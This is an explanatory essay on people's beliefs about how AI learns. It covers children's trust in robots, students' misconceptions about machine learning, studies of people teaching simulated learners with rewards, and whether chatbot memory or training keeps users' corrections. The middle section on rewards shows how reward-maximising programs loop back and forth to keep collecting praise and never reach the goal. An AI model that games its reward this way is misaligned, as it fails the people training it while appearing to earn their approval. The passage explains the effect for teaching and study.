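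Apologies had an odder effect. Six- and seven-year-olds were more likely to follow a robot than a woman when each had apologised. The odds were about 3.3 times as high, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 1.1 to 10.2, so the true difference could be very small or very large. The researchers had also registered a different analysis plan before settling on this one. I wouldn't put much weight on the result until somebody repeats it.

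The researchers suggest that a person who apologises may just be polite, whereas children don't expect politeness from a machine. Older children may therefore have taken the robot's apology as sincere, and perhaps as a promise not to repeat the mistake. A child who thought this would hold something like the human-like-learning belief. But the researchers didn't ask whether children expected the robot to improve, and in the game it got the next object wrong after apologising.

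Seeing the robot as human-like also did not lead people to rely on it more. Children were more likely to follow the robot if they thought it knew a lot of answers, but not if they thought it could think or tell good from bad. Adults who saw the robot as more human-like followed it less.

### What students believe before anyone teaches them

School students can explain their beliefs at more length than four-year-olds can. For *Exploring Students’ Preinstructional Mental Models of Machine Learning* (Marx, Leonhardt and colleagues, 2023), researchers in Dresden interviewed eight German students, most of them in eighth grade. The students tried face recognition on a phone and then ChatGPT, and explained how they thought each worked.

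Some students knew about neural networks. One described AI as striving for self-improvement, which is close to the belief that AI learns like a human. Another thought that developers had given ChatGPT some grammatical rules and a starting vocabulary, and that it then searched the internet for new words on its own. This explanation combines the belief that AI is a fixed program with the belief that it teaches itself, so one person can hold both.

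Marx, Witt and Leonhardt then analysed interviews with five students for *Identifying Secondary School Students' Misconceptions about Machine Learning* (2024) and named six misconceptions.

| Misconception | What the student believes | What usually happens |
|---|---|---|
| Programmed Behavior | Developers write the rules that the system follows | Developers write a training procedure, which sets the model's numbers |
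| Exactness | The results are precise and correct | The model calculates probabilities and can be wrong |
| Data Storage | The system saves its training data and uses them again later | Training data shape the model's numbers, and the model then works without them |
| Continuous Learning | The model keeps learning while people use it | The model stays fixed until developers train it again |
| User-trained Model | People train the model by using it | Developers train the model, sometimes with data from users |
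| Autonomous Data Acquisition | The system finds and selects its own training data | Developers choose the data or decide how a program will collect them |

"Programmed Behavior" is very close to the fixed-program belief. "Continuous Learning" and "User-trained Model" often go with the human-like-learning belief, but someone could hold either without thinking that the machine understands anything. They might only be wrong about when its numbers change, as some adult chatbot users are.

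A student who says that a phone with face unlock compares faces with stored data is right. The phone stores a numerical description of its owner's face and compares each new face with it. The student would be wrong to think that the phone also keeps all the other faces that developers used to train the model.

Interviews with five students can show that a belief exists but not how common it is. *Finnish 5th and 6th grade students' pre-instructional conceptions of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2022), a larger survey, found that the 195 pupils almost never mentioned the role of data in training AI and often described AI as a human-like technology with mental qualities. The German students, by contrast, knew that data were important, though most thought the system stored the data.

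The students' ages might explain some of this difference, and so might the research methods. The Finnish pupils answered a questionnaire about AI in general, and a child can easily leave something out of a written answer. The German students had just used two products, and an interviewer could ask them what they meant.

Group discussion can bring out more accurate ideas. In spring 2022, Morales-Navarro and Kafai (2024), in *Investigating Youths’ Everyday Understanding of Machine Learning Applications*, gave American teenagers objects such as a voice assistant and a baseball cap that reacted to cheering. The 11 teenagers they studied were aged 14 to 16. All were in a science programme outside school and nine had taken a computing course, but none had taken a course on machine learning.

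One of them, Jamar, first said that the cap contained a programmed example of a crowd at a Phillies game. A friend asked what would happen at another team's game. Jamar then decided that the team didn't matter, because the AI recognises cheering from examples and "there will be a pattern when you have examples." The question moved him from the idea of a stored recording to something much closer to machine learning. However, none of the teenagers explained how a machine gets from the examples to the pattern.

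Morales-Navarro and Kafai conclude that teachers can build on such ideas and shouldn't treat them only as errors. They object to research that assumes young people have coherent theories, since a student may explain the same cap in two ways within a minute. Their participants were unusually interested in science, so other teenagers may not do as well.

Earlier research doesn't establish how common any of these beliefs are. *Myths, mis- and preconceptions of artificial intelligence* (Bewersdorff, Zhai and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 25 studies of learners' beliefs about AI, selected from 591 records. Five reported that learners saw AI as human-like. Three reported a belief that AI works like the human brain, and one of those three also reported a belief that AI is nothing like the brain.

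These are counts of studies, not of people. The median study had only 81 participants, and the studies asked different questions. Bewersdorff and colleagues searched for studies on 13 and 14 December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release, so the review describes what learners thought before chatbots became common.

### A three-hour workshop for ninth-graders

*Impact of a Data-driven Teaching Approach on 9th Graders Conceptual Understanding* (Marx, Leonhardt and Bergner, 2026) describes an attempt to change students' beliefs by having them train a model. The students were 83 German ninth-graders who had never had lessons on machine learning.

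The students had to develop an app to recognise works of art in an imaginary museum. Working in pairs, they photographed 3D-printed figurines with a webcam and used a website called Teachable Machine to train a model on the photos. They then tested the model on pictures with different backgrounds and camera angles, calculated how often it was right, improved their photos and trained it again. Finally, they put the model into a simulated museum app. For most of the workshop the model was a black box, but at the end a teacher explained one simple kind of model, a decision tree, and the students played a game about it.

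The students took the same test before and after. It covers face recognition and ChatGPT, mostly through true-or-false statements. The maximum score is 51, and someone who guessed every answer would score about 25.

The average score rose from 26.4 to 31.0. A paired t-test, which compares each student's two scores, gave t(82) = 8.74 and p < 0.001, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. The average gain was 4.63 points, and the standard deviation of the gains works out at about 4.8. Dividing the average gain by the standard deviation gives an effect size of 0.96, which researchers would normally call large, though other measures could make the improvement look bigger or smaller.

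Marx and colleagues instead report the normalised gain, which is the share of the possible improvement that students achieved. The students could have gained 51 − 26.41 = 24.59 points on average, and they gained 4.63, so the normalised gain is 4.63 / 24.59 = 0.188. Researchers usually call a gain below 0.3 low. The two measures are compatible, because most students improved but still had a lot left to learn.

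The gains were also uneven. This table gives the normalised gain for each idea where the improvement was statistically reliable.

| What students had to understand | Face recognition | Text generation |
|---|---|---|
| Developers choose the training data | No reliable gain | 0.517 |
| Developers test a model to find out whether it works | 0.305 | 0.383 |
| Training and use are separate phases | 0.283 | 0.359 |
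| Training data must be good as well as plentiful | No reliable gain | No reliable gain |
| A trained model no longer needs its training data | No reliable gain | No reliable gain |
| Training sets the model's numbers, not a programmer | No reliable gain | No reliable gain |
| A model's answers are probabilities | No reliable gain | No reliable gain |

The most useful improvement for trust is probably in students' understanding of training and use. After three hours, students gave better answers to six statements linked to "Continuous Learning", so fewer of them thought that a model keeps learning after its release. Someone who knows that it does not keep learning has less reason to expect a correction to last.

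Students' ideas about what happens inside the model mostly stayed the same, and they still believed that systems store their training data and look things up in it. They had collected photos, pressed a button and received a working model, which gave them no way to tell whether the photos were still inside. It is more surprising that their understanding of data quality did not reliably improve, since they had spent much of the workshop improving their photos. They did get better at judging some individual statements about data quality.

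Students did worse on one question after the workshop, when fewer agreed with the correct statement that ChatGPT generates text using rules it has learned itself. Marx and colleagues suspect that the workshop stressed the developers' role so strongly that students underestimated the model's role. If so, the workshop, which weakened the false belief that models keep learning on their own, also strengthened the false belief that people write all the rules.

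The study had no comparison group, and the students took the second test straight after the workshop. Some of the improvement could have come from seeing the questions before, and nobody knows how much of it lasted. The larger gains for text generation are also odd, because the students had trained a model to classify images, which is more like face recognition.

Other attempts have had mixed results. In a 2024 study described by Marx and colleagues, a robotics course based on ordinary programming did not reliably change Italian fifth- and sixth-graders' ideas about AI. In another 2024 study, students who read texts written to challenge particular misconceptions became less likely to think that developers program everything a model does, though the size of the improvement was not reported.

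### Whether teachers should say that AI learns

The Raspberry Pi Foundation, a British charity that promotes computing education, thinks vocabulary is part of the problem. Its *How anthropomorphism hinders AI education* (2023) advises teachers to replace the phrase "AI learns" with "AI applications are designed to" do something. It also suggests replacing "see" with "detect" and "create" with "generate." The Foundation worries that words normally used for people lead students to imagine a machine with feelings or intentions, and to forget that people design these systems and decide how to use them.

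The phrase "designed to" also fits ordinary programs, such as the web shop in *Dive into Deep Learning*, whose developers wrote a rule for every event. A student who heard only this phrase couldn't tell a trained model from an ordinary program. The Raspberry Pi Foundation's *The effects of anthropomorphisation on students’ mental models of AI* (2025) offers a better alternative, "AI developers trained the system to…", which mentions both the developers and the training.

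Removing human verbs from an explanation doesn't guarantee that it is correct. The same guide, which is meant to prevent misconceptions, gives a sample description of a language model without these verbs, but the description contains the "Data Storage" misconception. According to the description, the system breaks up the user's prompt and "compares it to a vast dataset of text" on which it was trained.

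Another reason for caution is that students in the German workshop, which emphasised developers as the Foundation recommends, became less likely to say that a model had learned its own rules. The researchers weren't testing vocabulary, so this doesn't show that the Foundation's phrases would have the same effect, but somebody ought to check.

The Foundation accepts that comparisons to humans help younger learners understand complicated scientific ideas, and cites a 2024 study by Tang and Hammer of the stories that elementary students tell about how things work. But it argues that these comparisons are safer when the subject is obviously not a person. Students are unlikely to think the sea has feelings when they hear that it "wants" to follow the moon, but they might well take the same kind of language literally when the subject is a monkey or an AI system.

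Williams and colleagues took the opposite approach with preschoolers. They taught algorithms through the robot's "mind" and asked, for example, what the robot would play in rock-paper-scissors if it "thinks" Sally will play paper. Of 39 children who had failed an earlier question about a boy with a mistaken belief, 28 answered the robot question correctly. The researchers argue that reasoning about the robot improved the children's grasp of other minds. But a child could get the answer by remembering that scissors beat paper, without thinking about anybody's beliefs.

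Children who understood the activities best also saw the robot as more human. Among the quarter with the highest scores, 73 percent said robots were more like people than toys, while 53 percent of the lowest-scoring quarter said they were more like toys. Comparing the robot to a person may have helped children learn but also made them see it as more human, which is the trade-off that worries the Foundation. Or children who already saw robots as people may have found it easier to answer questions about what a robot thinks.

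How children talk about a machine may depend as much on what they have done with it as on what adults call it. Williams and colleagues describe research from 2008 in which kindergarten children who programmed a robot explained its behaviour in technical terms, even when that behaviour became complicated. When the same children saw robots they hadn't programmed, they went back to talking about what the robots wanted.

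So far, neither side has properly tested its advice on how to talk about AI. The Foundation's 2023 article includes the caveat "If we are correct in our approach" and reports no trial, and its later guide relies on research about related questions. Williams and colleagues had no group that learned the same material without the robot's "mind." In a fair test, similar classes would get the same lesson, each in one of the two vocabularies. Every student would correct one of the machine's mistakes, then predict what it will answer tomorrow when somebody else asks the same question.

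## People who train a simulated learner with rewards

The children in the Boston classrooms taught their robot by sorting pictures into groups. People can also teach a machine by praising or scolding it while it works, and how they do it gives some idea of what they think the machine understands. Researchers studied adults teaching simulated learners this way in 2006 and 2019.

Both studies concern reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its parameters to choose actions that bring a higher total reward. Engineers usually write a rule that sets the reward, such as one point for winning a game. If a person gives the reward instead, the program still treats it as a number to increase, whatever the person meant by it.

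### Teaching Sophie to bake a cake

In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, 2006), 18 people taught a virtual robot called Sophie to bake a cake in a video game. Sophie had to put flour and eggs in a bowl, stir them with a spoon, move the batter to a tray and put the tray in the oven. She could only turn, pick something up, put it down or use it, but the kitchen could be in about 10,000 different states. Some mistakes, such as putting the eggs in the oven, brought an automatic reward of −1 and restarted the game.

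Players could guide Sophie only with rewards, not commands. They dragged the mouse up to send a positive reward, as high as 1, or down to send a negative one, as low as −1. They could also click on an object first. According to the instructions, this told Sophie which object the reward was about, but the program ignored their choice.

For each action in each situation, the program kept an estimate of the total reward that would follow, and it usually chose the action with the highest estimate. Suppose Sophie has just turned to face the shelf, which holds an empty bowl. A player who wants her to pick up the bowl clicks on it and sends +1. The program credits the reward to turning, her last action. It moves the estimate for turning 30 percent of the way towards the new evidence, so an estimate of 0 becomes 0.3 if the estimates for her next actions are also 0. The estimate for picking up the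 bowl stays the same.

Fifteen of the 18 players sent rewards about the bowl or tray while it sat empty on the shelf, which Thomaz and colleagues interpret as an attempt to guide Sophie's next action. For eight players, fewer than half of the object-specific rewards were about the object Sophie had used last. In interviews, many players said they had used these rewards to show which object Sophie should or shouldn't use next, while others said they hadn't understood what the rewards meant to Sophie.

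Thomaz and colleagues conclude that people tend to treat other entities as intentional agents, and note that they hadn't given Sophie any behaviour designed to encourage this. But the instructions did encourage it, by calling the rewards "messages" and describing a click on an object as a way of saying, "Sophie, this is what I'm talking about." A player who then clicked on the bowl to point at it was following the instructions. The game is therefore better evidence that people want to comment on future actions than that they would talk this way to any learning program.

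Players also gave mostly positive rewards, 69.8 percent on average, and most did so even in the first quarter of the game, before Sophie was doing well. Some said they believed Sophie would learn better from positive feedback. Another possible reason is that Sophie didn't visibly react to negative rewards, so players may have thought the program was ignoring them. In the O'Reilly interview *Brad Knox on creating a strong illusion of life*, the researcher also mentions a bias towards positive rewards and says that people with no knowledge of AI "deeply violate" the assumptions of reinforcement learning.

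The players' ideas about Sophie improved as they played. Many tried rewards tied to particular objects, noticed that these "did not seem to be working" and correctly gave them up. Players sent more rewards over the first three quarters of training, although the researchers had expected fewer as the novelty wore off. Several said they had realised that their feedback was helping even when Sophie showed no immediate response. Many described Sophie as learning in stages, with sudden large improvements, which is how this kind of program's learning tends to look to an observer.

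Only one of the 18 failed to teach Sophie the task, so a teacher can misunderstand a learning program and still train it. However, these teachers' experience with machine learning may have helped them. They gave it a mean rating of 3.7 out of 7, which the researchers considered above average.

### A separate way to guide Sophie

If people want to comment on the next action, designers can give them a way to do it. Thomaz's (2006) doctoral thesis, *Socially Guided Machine Learning*, describes one later version of the game in which players still sent rewards by dragging the mouse, but could also right-click on an object to direct Sophie's attention to it. Thomaz compared failed attempts and first successes with and without this option, and found that Sophie learned better when non-experts had it.

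This doesn't show that players stopped using rewards to guide the program once they had another way to do so. Pointing at the right object gives the program extra information, which should help even if people's rewards are as confusing as before. The evidence about encouragement is more direct. In 2008, Thomaz and Breazeal reported that players used ordinary rewards less to motivate Sophie when they had a separate button for it.

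Thomaz also changed what players could see. In one version, Sophie looked at an object before acting. Players who saw this gave less guidance than other players when Sophie had few actions to choose from, and more when there were many. In another version, Sophie responded to a negative reward by trying to undo its last action, for example by putting down something it had just picked up. Thomaz reports that treating positive and negative feedback differently made learning more efficient and robust. *Sophie's Kitchen*, the MIT Media Lab's short account of the project, likewise concludes that a program designed around people's teaching habits learns faster.

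### How praise can teach a program to go in circles

Rewarding the wrong action slows a program's learning, but a teacher who rewards only the right actions can still teach the wrong behaviour. Suppose a teacher wants a program to follow a path to a house. The teacher gives +1 whenever the program steps onto the path, −0.5 whenever it steps off, and +1 when it enters the house, which ends the lesson.

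A human pupil would probably take the praise to mean that the path leads the right way, and carry on to the house. A program that maximises total reward can get more reward by repeatedly stepping off the path and back on. Each loop gains it −0.5 + 1 = 0.5. After three loops it has gained 1.5, already more than the reward for entering the house, and it can keep looping.

Whether the program does this depends on how heavily it weights later rewards. Reinforcement-learning programs usually multiply a reward by a number between 0 and 1, called the discount factor, for each step of delay. If the discount factor is γ, one loop starting from the path is worth −0.5 + γ. The next loop begins two steps later, so it is worth γ² times as much, and so on. Looping forever is worth (γ − 0.5) / (1 − γ²).

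| Discount factor | Value of looping forever | Value of entering the house now | What the program does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | Enters the house |
| 0.75 | 0.57 | 1 | Enters the house |
| 0.9 | 2.11 | 1 | Loops |
| 0.99 | 24.62 | 1 | Loops |

The program that loops is working correctly, because looping brings the most reward. A more short-sighted program reaches the house only because it gives less weight to the rewards from looping. Sophie's program used a discount factor of 0.75, which may have helped protect its teachers from this problem, although nobody tested that.

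The teacher could remove the loop by making the penalty for leaving the path larger than the reward for returning, or by no longer praising steps the program has already learned. A teacher who thinks of rewards as incentives should make one of these changes, but one who thinks of them as messages has no reason to, because "yes, that's the right way" remains true however often the program takes the step.

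### Teaching a dog to walk to the house

*People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) used such loops to find out which way people think. Participants taught virtual dogs on a grid of nine squares. Each dog started in the bottom left corner and had to go up two squares and then right two squares to reach a house, without entering the garden that filled the other four squares. After each step, participants could respond with anything from an electric shock to "a few delicious treats," with scolding, doing nothing and praise in between.

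In the first experiment, 24 dogs each took a single step, and together these steps covered every possible move on the grid. Participants' responses therefore showed how they would reward any route. Of the 39 participants who gave usable answers, 36 rewarded at least one loop that would leave a dog better off than if it had received no feedback.

The participants also seemed to know that dogs would like some of these loops. When asked whether a dog would prefer various mixtures of feedback to no feedback, 32 of the 39 said it would prefer two scoldings followed by three praises. For the longer loops through the garden, the researchers used each participant's answers to decide whether the loop was attractive. So most participants could see that a mixture of praise and scolding might be pleasant overall, but they didn't arrange their feedback to stop a dog from seeking it out.

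Participants used rewards and punishments differently. Fifteen rewarded correct steps and punished incorrect ones. Another 16 rewarded almost any step onto the path, even in the wrong direction, as if to signal that being on the path was acceptable. A dog trying to maximize its rewards could have kept earning them by walking back and forth along the path.

A scale that mixes praise and scolding with shocks and treats could be hard to interpret, because praise and scolding are naturally messages, while shocks and treats are naturally incentives. The researchers therefore gave 40 people a scale with only physical feedback (a shock, a tap, a rub and a biscuit) and another 40 a scale with only spoken feedback. Thirty-six people in the physical group and 35 in the spoken group created attractive loops. People seem to use even an electric shock to tell a dog that it went the wrong way.

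Two further experiments tested whether people would stop rewarding the early steps once a dog had learned them. Participants trained one dog over several "game days." After two days of perfect performance, the full six-step loop through the garden still earned an average of 0.67, on a scale where the best treat was worth 1. After seven perfect days, the average had fallen to 0.19, which was not reliably different from zero. However, participants were still rewarding each correct step, so other loops could have remained attractive. They reduced their rewards much more slowly than someone trying to remove a loop would need to.

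### Whether the algorithm is at fault

One reply is that the teachers are behaving sensibly and the algorithm is badly designed. If people use rewards as messages, engineers should build programs that interpret them that way. Ho and colleagues tested two such programs.

These programs treat feedback as evidence about which behaviour the teacher wants. On the nine-square grid, a complete plan gives one direction for each of the eight squares outside the house. Three of these squares are corners with two possible moves, four are edges with three, and the centre has four, so there are 2³ × 3⁴ × 4 = 2,592 possible plans. One program began by treating them all as equally likely. After each piece of feedback, it raised the probability of the plans that fitted the feedback and lowered that of the rest.

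Suppose a teacher praises correct steps 90 percent of the time and incorrect steps 10 percent of the time (these numbers are invented). From the starting square, a dog can go up or right, and each is equally likely to be correct. If the dog goes up and the teacher praises it, the probability that up is correct rises from 50 to 90 percent. If the teacher praises the same step again, it rises to about 99 percent. More praise raises the probability further but gives the program no reason to go back and repeat the step. To do this, the program needs only a rule about how teachers' feedback relates to their goals, not an understanding of the teacher.

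Ho and colleagues ran three experiments with 180 participants each. Participants taught a learner controlled by one of six programs. Two of the programs treated feedback as evidence, and four maximised reward. The learner was a dog in two of the experiments and a four-year-old boy called Alex in the third, who had to reach the bathroom without walking on a white carpet. Participants had ten game days of up to ten steps each.

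Participants taught all six kinds of program to stay mostly on the path. But in all three experiments, people whose program treated feedback as evidence were more likely to teach it the whole task. The reward-maximising programs often kept collecting praise on the path without going into the house. In the first experiment, participants did worst with the programs that were best at maximising reward, because those programs were best at finding ways to keep collecting praise without finishing the task.

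So the reply is right that changing the algorithm helps. Ho and colleagues also cite research from 2013 and 2014 in which people found it easier to teach machines that treated feedback as a signal. Another possible remedy is to make programs value only immediate rewards, but the researchers point out that such programs can't usefully apply what they learn to later actions.

Designers can't assume that a program that treats feedback as evidence will interpret it correctly. The second program considered only 398 plans, all of which made sense if each square was good, bad or neutral in itself. In the dog experiments, people taught it less successfully than the first, because it tended to conclude that the path was a good place to be rather than a way to reach the house. It could eventually recover from this mistake.

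The reward-maximising programs could learn the task. In simulations, all six programs learned it from a teacher who gave a large reward only for reaching the house, and mild punishments for entering the garden or walking backwards. Human teachers could have done the same, but most didn't discover this. Ho and colleagues note that experts also overlook such loops, so the mistake isn't limited to people who have never studied machine learning.

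### What the teachers believed

People who praise a learner for approaching a goal seem to assume that it will work out what the goal is. This assumption is part of the belief in human-like learning, but the researchers inferred it from how people taught. The praise may have been only a habit, like thanking a voice assistant without believing that it appreciates the thanks.

It is also uncertain how far the 2019 results apply to machines. Participants taught virtual dogs and a virtual child, and real dogs and children may well interpret praise as a message. *Punishment*, a 2020 paper, reports a similar assumption about punishment. People expected punishment that carried a message to work just as well when the recipient lost nothing. Ho and colleagues say they didn't test how people teach something described as AI or a robot. If they had described the learner as a program that collects points,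 participants might have noticed the loops sooner.

Sophie's players abandoned a technique that didn't work, while the people training dogs and Alex kept rewarding loops that the learner was exploiting. They gave the reward-maximising programs no less praise for the early steps than the others. The groups may have differed because a player could see that clicking on the bowl had no effect, whereas someone whose dog wandered about on the path had to realise that praise was causing the problem. A teacher who thought the dog hadn't understood yet would naturally give it more praise.

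Teachers can also take credit for improvement that they didn't cause. In the two experiments where one dog improved over several days, the researchers had programmed the improvement in advance, and feedback had no effect on it. In the shorter one, none of the 37 participants included in the analysis gave the dog the lowest rating for responsiveness, and the average was 3.45 out of 5. All 37 rated their own training above the middle of the scale. Their mistake was understandable, because the researchers had told them that they were training the dog and that their bonus depended on how well it did. They judged the dog's current ability very accurately (an average correlation of 0.95 with its true ability), so people can accurately judge how well a learner performs while misunderstanding why it improved.

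Neither study measured trust. Ho and colleagues asked about ability, improvement and responsiveness, and Thomaz and colleagues interviewed players about how they had taught. The decision to stop training Sophie was the closest thing to a measure of reliance. Players chose when to stop, Sophie then had to bake the cake alone, and the players earned between $5 and $10 depending on the result. Stopping therefore suggests that a player thought Sophie was ready, although some players may just have been bored. Thomaz and colleagues didn't analyse the decision as a measure of reliance.

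The thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons on many chatbots are similarly ambiguous. A user might press thumbs-up because an answer is correct, because it is friendly, or to ask for more answers like it, and the button sends the same signal each time. Sophie's players could see what happened next and change their approach, but chatbot users usually can't see whether their rating changed anything, so they are unlikely to find out if they have misunderstood what the button does.

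## Chatbot users who expect the program to learn from them

A traveller asks a chatbot when the last ferry leaves an island, and it answers nine o'clock. The traveller has the timetable and replies that the ferry leaves at seven. The chatbot apologises and writes a new plan for the day around the right time. A week later the traveller asks again in a new conversation. The chatbot's answer this time depends on what happened to the correction.

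### Where a correction goes

Within the first conversation, the correction works because the program keeps sending it to the model. The programmer Willison (2024) explains in *Training is not the same as chatting* that the model keeps no record between messages. Each time the user writes something, the program gives the model the whole conversation so far, and the model continues it. The traveller's remark about seven o'clock is part of that input, so a fixed model produces a different output. The one-number model's output likewise changes when someone changes x and leaves w alone. A model can take in only a certain amount of text, so in a very long conversation the correction may drop out of the input.

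The program may also save the correction as a note. ChatGPT can draw on saved memories, past chats, files and connected apps such as Gmail, according to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, as of late October 2026. Willison describes the original version of ChatGPT's memory as a fairly simple trick in which the program added short notes to the model's input without showing them to the user. Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, saves notes by topic during a chat. Anthropic says in *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* that when a user edits a topic, the change applies to every later conversation. Gemini users can correct a summary of what the chatbot has stored about them, according to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*.

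The traveller can't assume that the program saved the ferry time. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Das and colleagues, 2026) analysed the chat histories of 80 regular ChatGPT users, who had obtained them under European data protection law. In conversations that produced at least one saved memory, 2,050 of the users' 22,971 messages (about 9 percent) led to one. The share across all conversations must be lower. Only 4 percent of the memories followed an explicit request, such as "remember." *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) reports almost the same figure, 4.64 percent of 7,051 memory updates. So the software usually decides what to save. ChatGPT can now search old chats too, so a detail may come back even if it never became a saved memory.

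The correction could also help to train a later model. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* states that the company trains ChatGPT further on people's conversations unless they opt out. Training is on by default for personal accounts and off for business ones, according to OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on but disable model training*. Since October 2025, Anthropic has required people with personal accounts to choose whether to allow training on their chats. Google may train on chats if the "Keep activity" setting is on. Its reviewers also read some of the chats and suggest better responses, so a reviewer who looked up the timetable could turn the traveller's complaint into a better answer.

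If a user who has opted out of training rates a reply with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, OpenAI may still train on the entire conversation. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* describes a similar policy, under which the company stores the conversation for up to five years and may train on it.

Even if the correction reaches the training data, it may not change the answer. A model isn't a database, as Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* confirms, so there is no entry for the last ferry that the company could overwrite.

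A single correction can have little effect even when the developer trains the model on it. Suppose the one-number model multiplies x by w = 2.6, so it returns 5.2 for x = 2, and a user says the answer should be 6. The developer retrains the model on 1,000 examples with x = 2, of which 999 give the old answer and one gives the user's. The prediction with the lowest average squared error is the average of the answers, (999 × 5.2 + 6) / 1,000 = 5.2008. The model has learned from the user, but the change is too small to notice. A large model can accommodate exceptions, so it could learn the correction better, but a user can't know whether it will.

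Finally, the correction may have no effect beyond that chat. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all offer temporary or "incognito" chats, which normally neither add to the program's memory nor help to train a model.

| Where the correction goes | What it changes | Who might get the right ferry time |
|---|---|---|
| The current conversation | The model's input | The traveller, until the conversation ends or gets too long |
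| A saved note or a searchable old chat | The model's input | The traveller, in later conversations |
| Training data | The numbers in a later model | Possibly anyone who uses that model |
| Nowhere | Nothing | Nobody |

### Why people expect corrections to last

The first two rows of the table look like learning to the user, because the chatbot was wrong, the user explained the mistake, and the next answer was right. In Axios' *ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you* (2025), a reporter describes once asking ChatGPT for a vegetarian meal plan without lentils. ChatGPT still took the dislike of lentils into account in later chats.

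Chatbot companies also describe their products as learning from users, so people can get this belief from the companies themselves. In June 2026, OpenAI announced a new version of a process it calls "dreaming," which goes through past chats in the background and updates what ChatGPT stores about a user. In the announcement, *Dreaming*, the company says memory helps ChatGPT "learn your preferences, projects, and constraints." On a help page from around February 2026, quoted in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, OpenAI told users that "you can teach ChatGPT something new by simply saying it." Anthropic describes Claude with memory as a collaborator that "builds understanding over time."

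The belief that a chatbot learns from its user has also become more accurate since 2024. In May of that year, Willison said he had heard from people who spent weeks pasting information into ChatGPT to train a better bot, and he called this a waste of time. OpenAI had launched saved memories only the month before, and ChatGPT couldn't draw on the rest of a user's old chats until April 2025. If someone did the same thing today with memory switched on, ChatGPT could retrieve some of the information later, though the user would still have the same model as everyone else.

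### Remembering a preference and getting facts right

A user is the best authority on whether they like lentils. If the program saves the preference and applies it, its meal plans will suit that user better, and in Mitchell's terms the system has improved at the task of planning meals for this person. OpenAI measures something similar in its own tests. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* gives the results:

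| What OpenAI tested | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts about the user | 67.9% | 82.8% |
| Following the user's preferences | 55.3% | 71.3% |
| Staying accurate as time passes | 52.2% | 75.1% |

These are large gains in a year, although the newer system still failed to follow preferences in more than a quarter of the tests. All three measures concern how well ChatGPT uses information about the user, so a system could score 100 percent on each and be no better at answering questions about ferry times.

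Suppose a chatbot gives the wrong time for 20 of 100 ferries. A traveller asks about 25 of them, finds five errors and corrects each one. If the program saves the five corrections and always uses them, it will be right about all 25. It will still be wrong about 15 of the other 75, the same 20 percent error rate as before. A capable model might detect from the saved corrections that all five errors came from an old winter timetable, and warn the traveller about the other times. It could do that only with abilities it already had, and only if the program put the corrections in its input.

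Memory can even make answers worse. Dash and colleagues found that 84 percent of saved memories were directly grounded in what the user had said, but users can be wrong. If the traveller misread the timetable, an accurate record of what they said will preserve the mistake. Notes also go out of date. OpenAI gives the example of a user who once asked for dinner suggestions in Singapore and, long after flying home to California, gets a list of Singapore restaurants open at five in the morning. The company says its new system revises such notes as time passes.

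### What users say about memory

In *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 people in China, most of them students in their twenties, about how they thought ChatGPT's memory worked. "RAG" stands for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches stored text and adds what it finds to the model's input. The researchers held the interviews online in Chinese, then sorted the answers into four mental models, which are much the same as folk theories.

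Some participants thought memory lasted only as long as one conversation. Others thought of it as further training. One described the program as "comprehensively collecting new information" and then training again on top of the original data. Another wondered whether the company was relabelling old chats and putting them into the model. A third group, often people with some technical background, thought the program actively processed what they wrote, for example by summarising it. Participants in every group, including an AI researcher who had never used the feature, admitted that they weren't sure.

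The people who described further training came closest to saying that the chatbot learns from its users. Zhang and colleagues treat this as a misunderstanding, and training is indeed not how a preference carries over from one chat to the next. But OpenAI may train on both chats and remembered information when the user's settings allow it, so these participants described a real process and credited it with what the memory feature does. A saved note can change the same user's next conversation, while training can change a later model for everyone.

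The third group gave the best explanations. One participant said that the program adds the earlier dialogue to each new question, which is almost exactly how Willison explains a single conversation. Another suggested that it picks out points worth remembering and puts them "in a separate 'memory'." This describes saved memories well, and they don't require any training.

Even the view that memory ends with the conversation was correct for ChatGPT before April 2024, and it still is for anyone who has switched memory off. Many participants also used other chatbots, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that some were talking about other kinds of memory. The interviews therefore show the range of ideas among educated young users, but not how common each idea is. The researchers also don't report how many people held each one.

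Several participants had seen memory go wrong. One, who studied combustion, found that the chatbot brought up old combustion questions in answers about unrelated coursework. A chatbot can evidently also fail to apply a correction that is still in the text it is processing. Another participant asked for changes to some code, but the chatbot "kept modifying the code according to the first requirement's standard," and the participant eventually gave up and started again in a new chat.

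Later interviews suggest that people expect a machine's memory to be better than this. For *AI Never Forgets*, Chen, Molina and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 ChatGPT users from diverse backgrounds. Compared with human memory, participants saw ChatGPT's as unforgetting, detailed, accurate and unemotional. Most were unpleasantly surprised to learn what it had stored about them. Someone could believe that ChatGPT's memory has all four qualities without thinking that the chatbot learns from what it stores. The first two beliefs also overstate what ChatGPT remembers, since OpenAI states that memory doesn't keep every detail of every conversation.

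### Signs of the belief in programmers' chats

Interviews depend on what people can put into words. O'Brien, Alves and colleagues (2025), in *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, looked for mistaken beliefs in what people had typed. They began with a workshop in November 2024, where about 45 software engineering researchers listed misunderstandings they had come across. The list includes "continuous training," which covers people who don't realise that a model's training data stop at a certain date, and people who expect a tool to learn from their feedback or coding habits when it can't.

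The researchers then took a random sample of 500 conversations about the programming language Python from a public collection called WildChat. The conversations date from April 2023 to May 2024. Users talked to versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on a free website that had no memory of earlier chats and couldn't search the web. The researchers excluded 92 conversations that weren't in English or weren't about Python, which left 408 to analyse.

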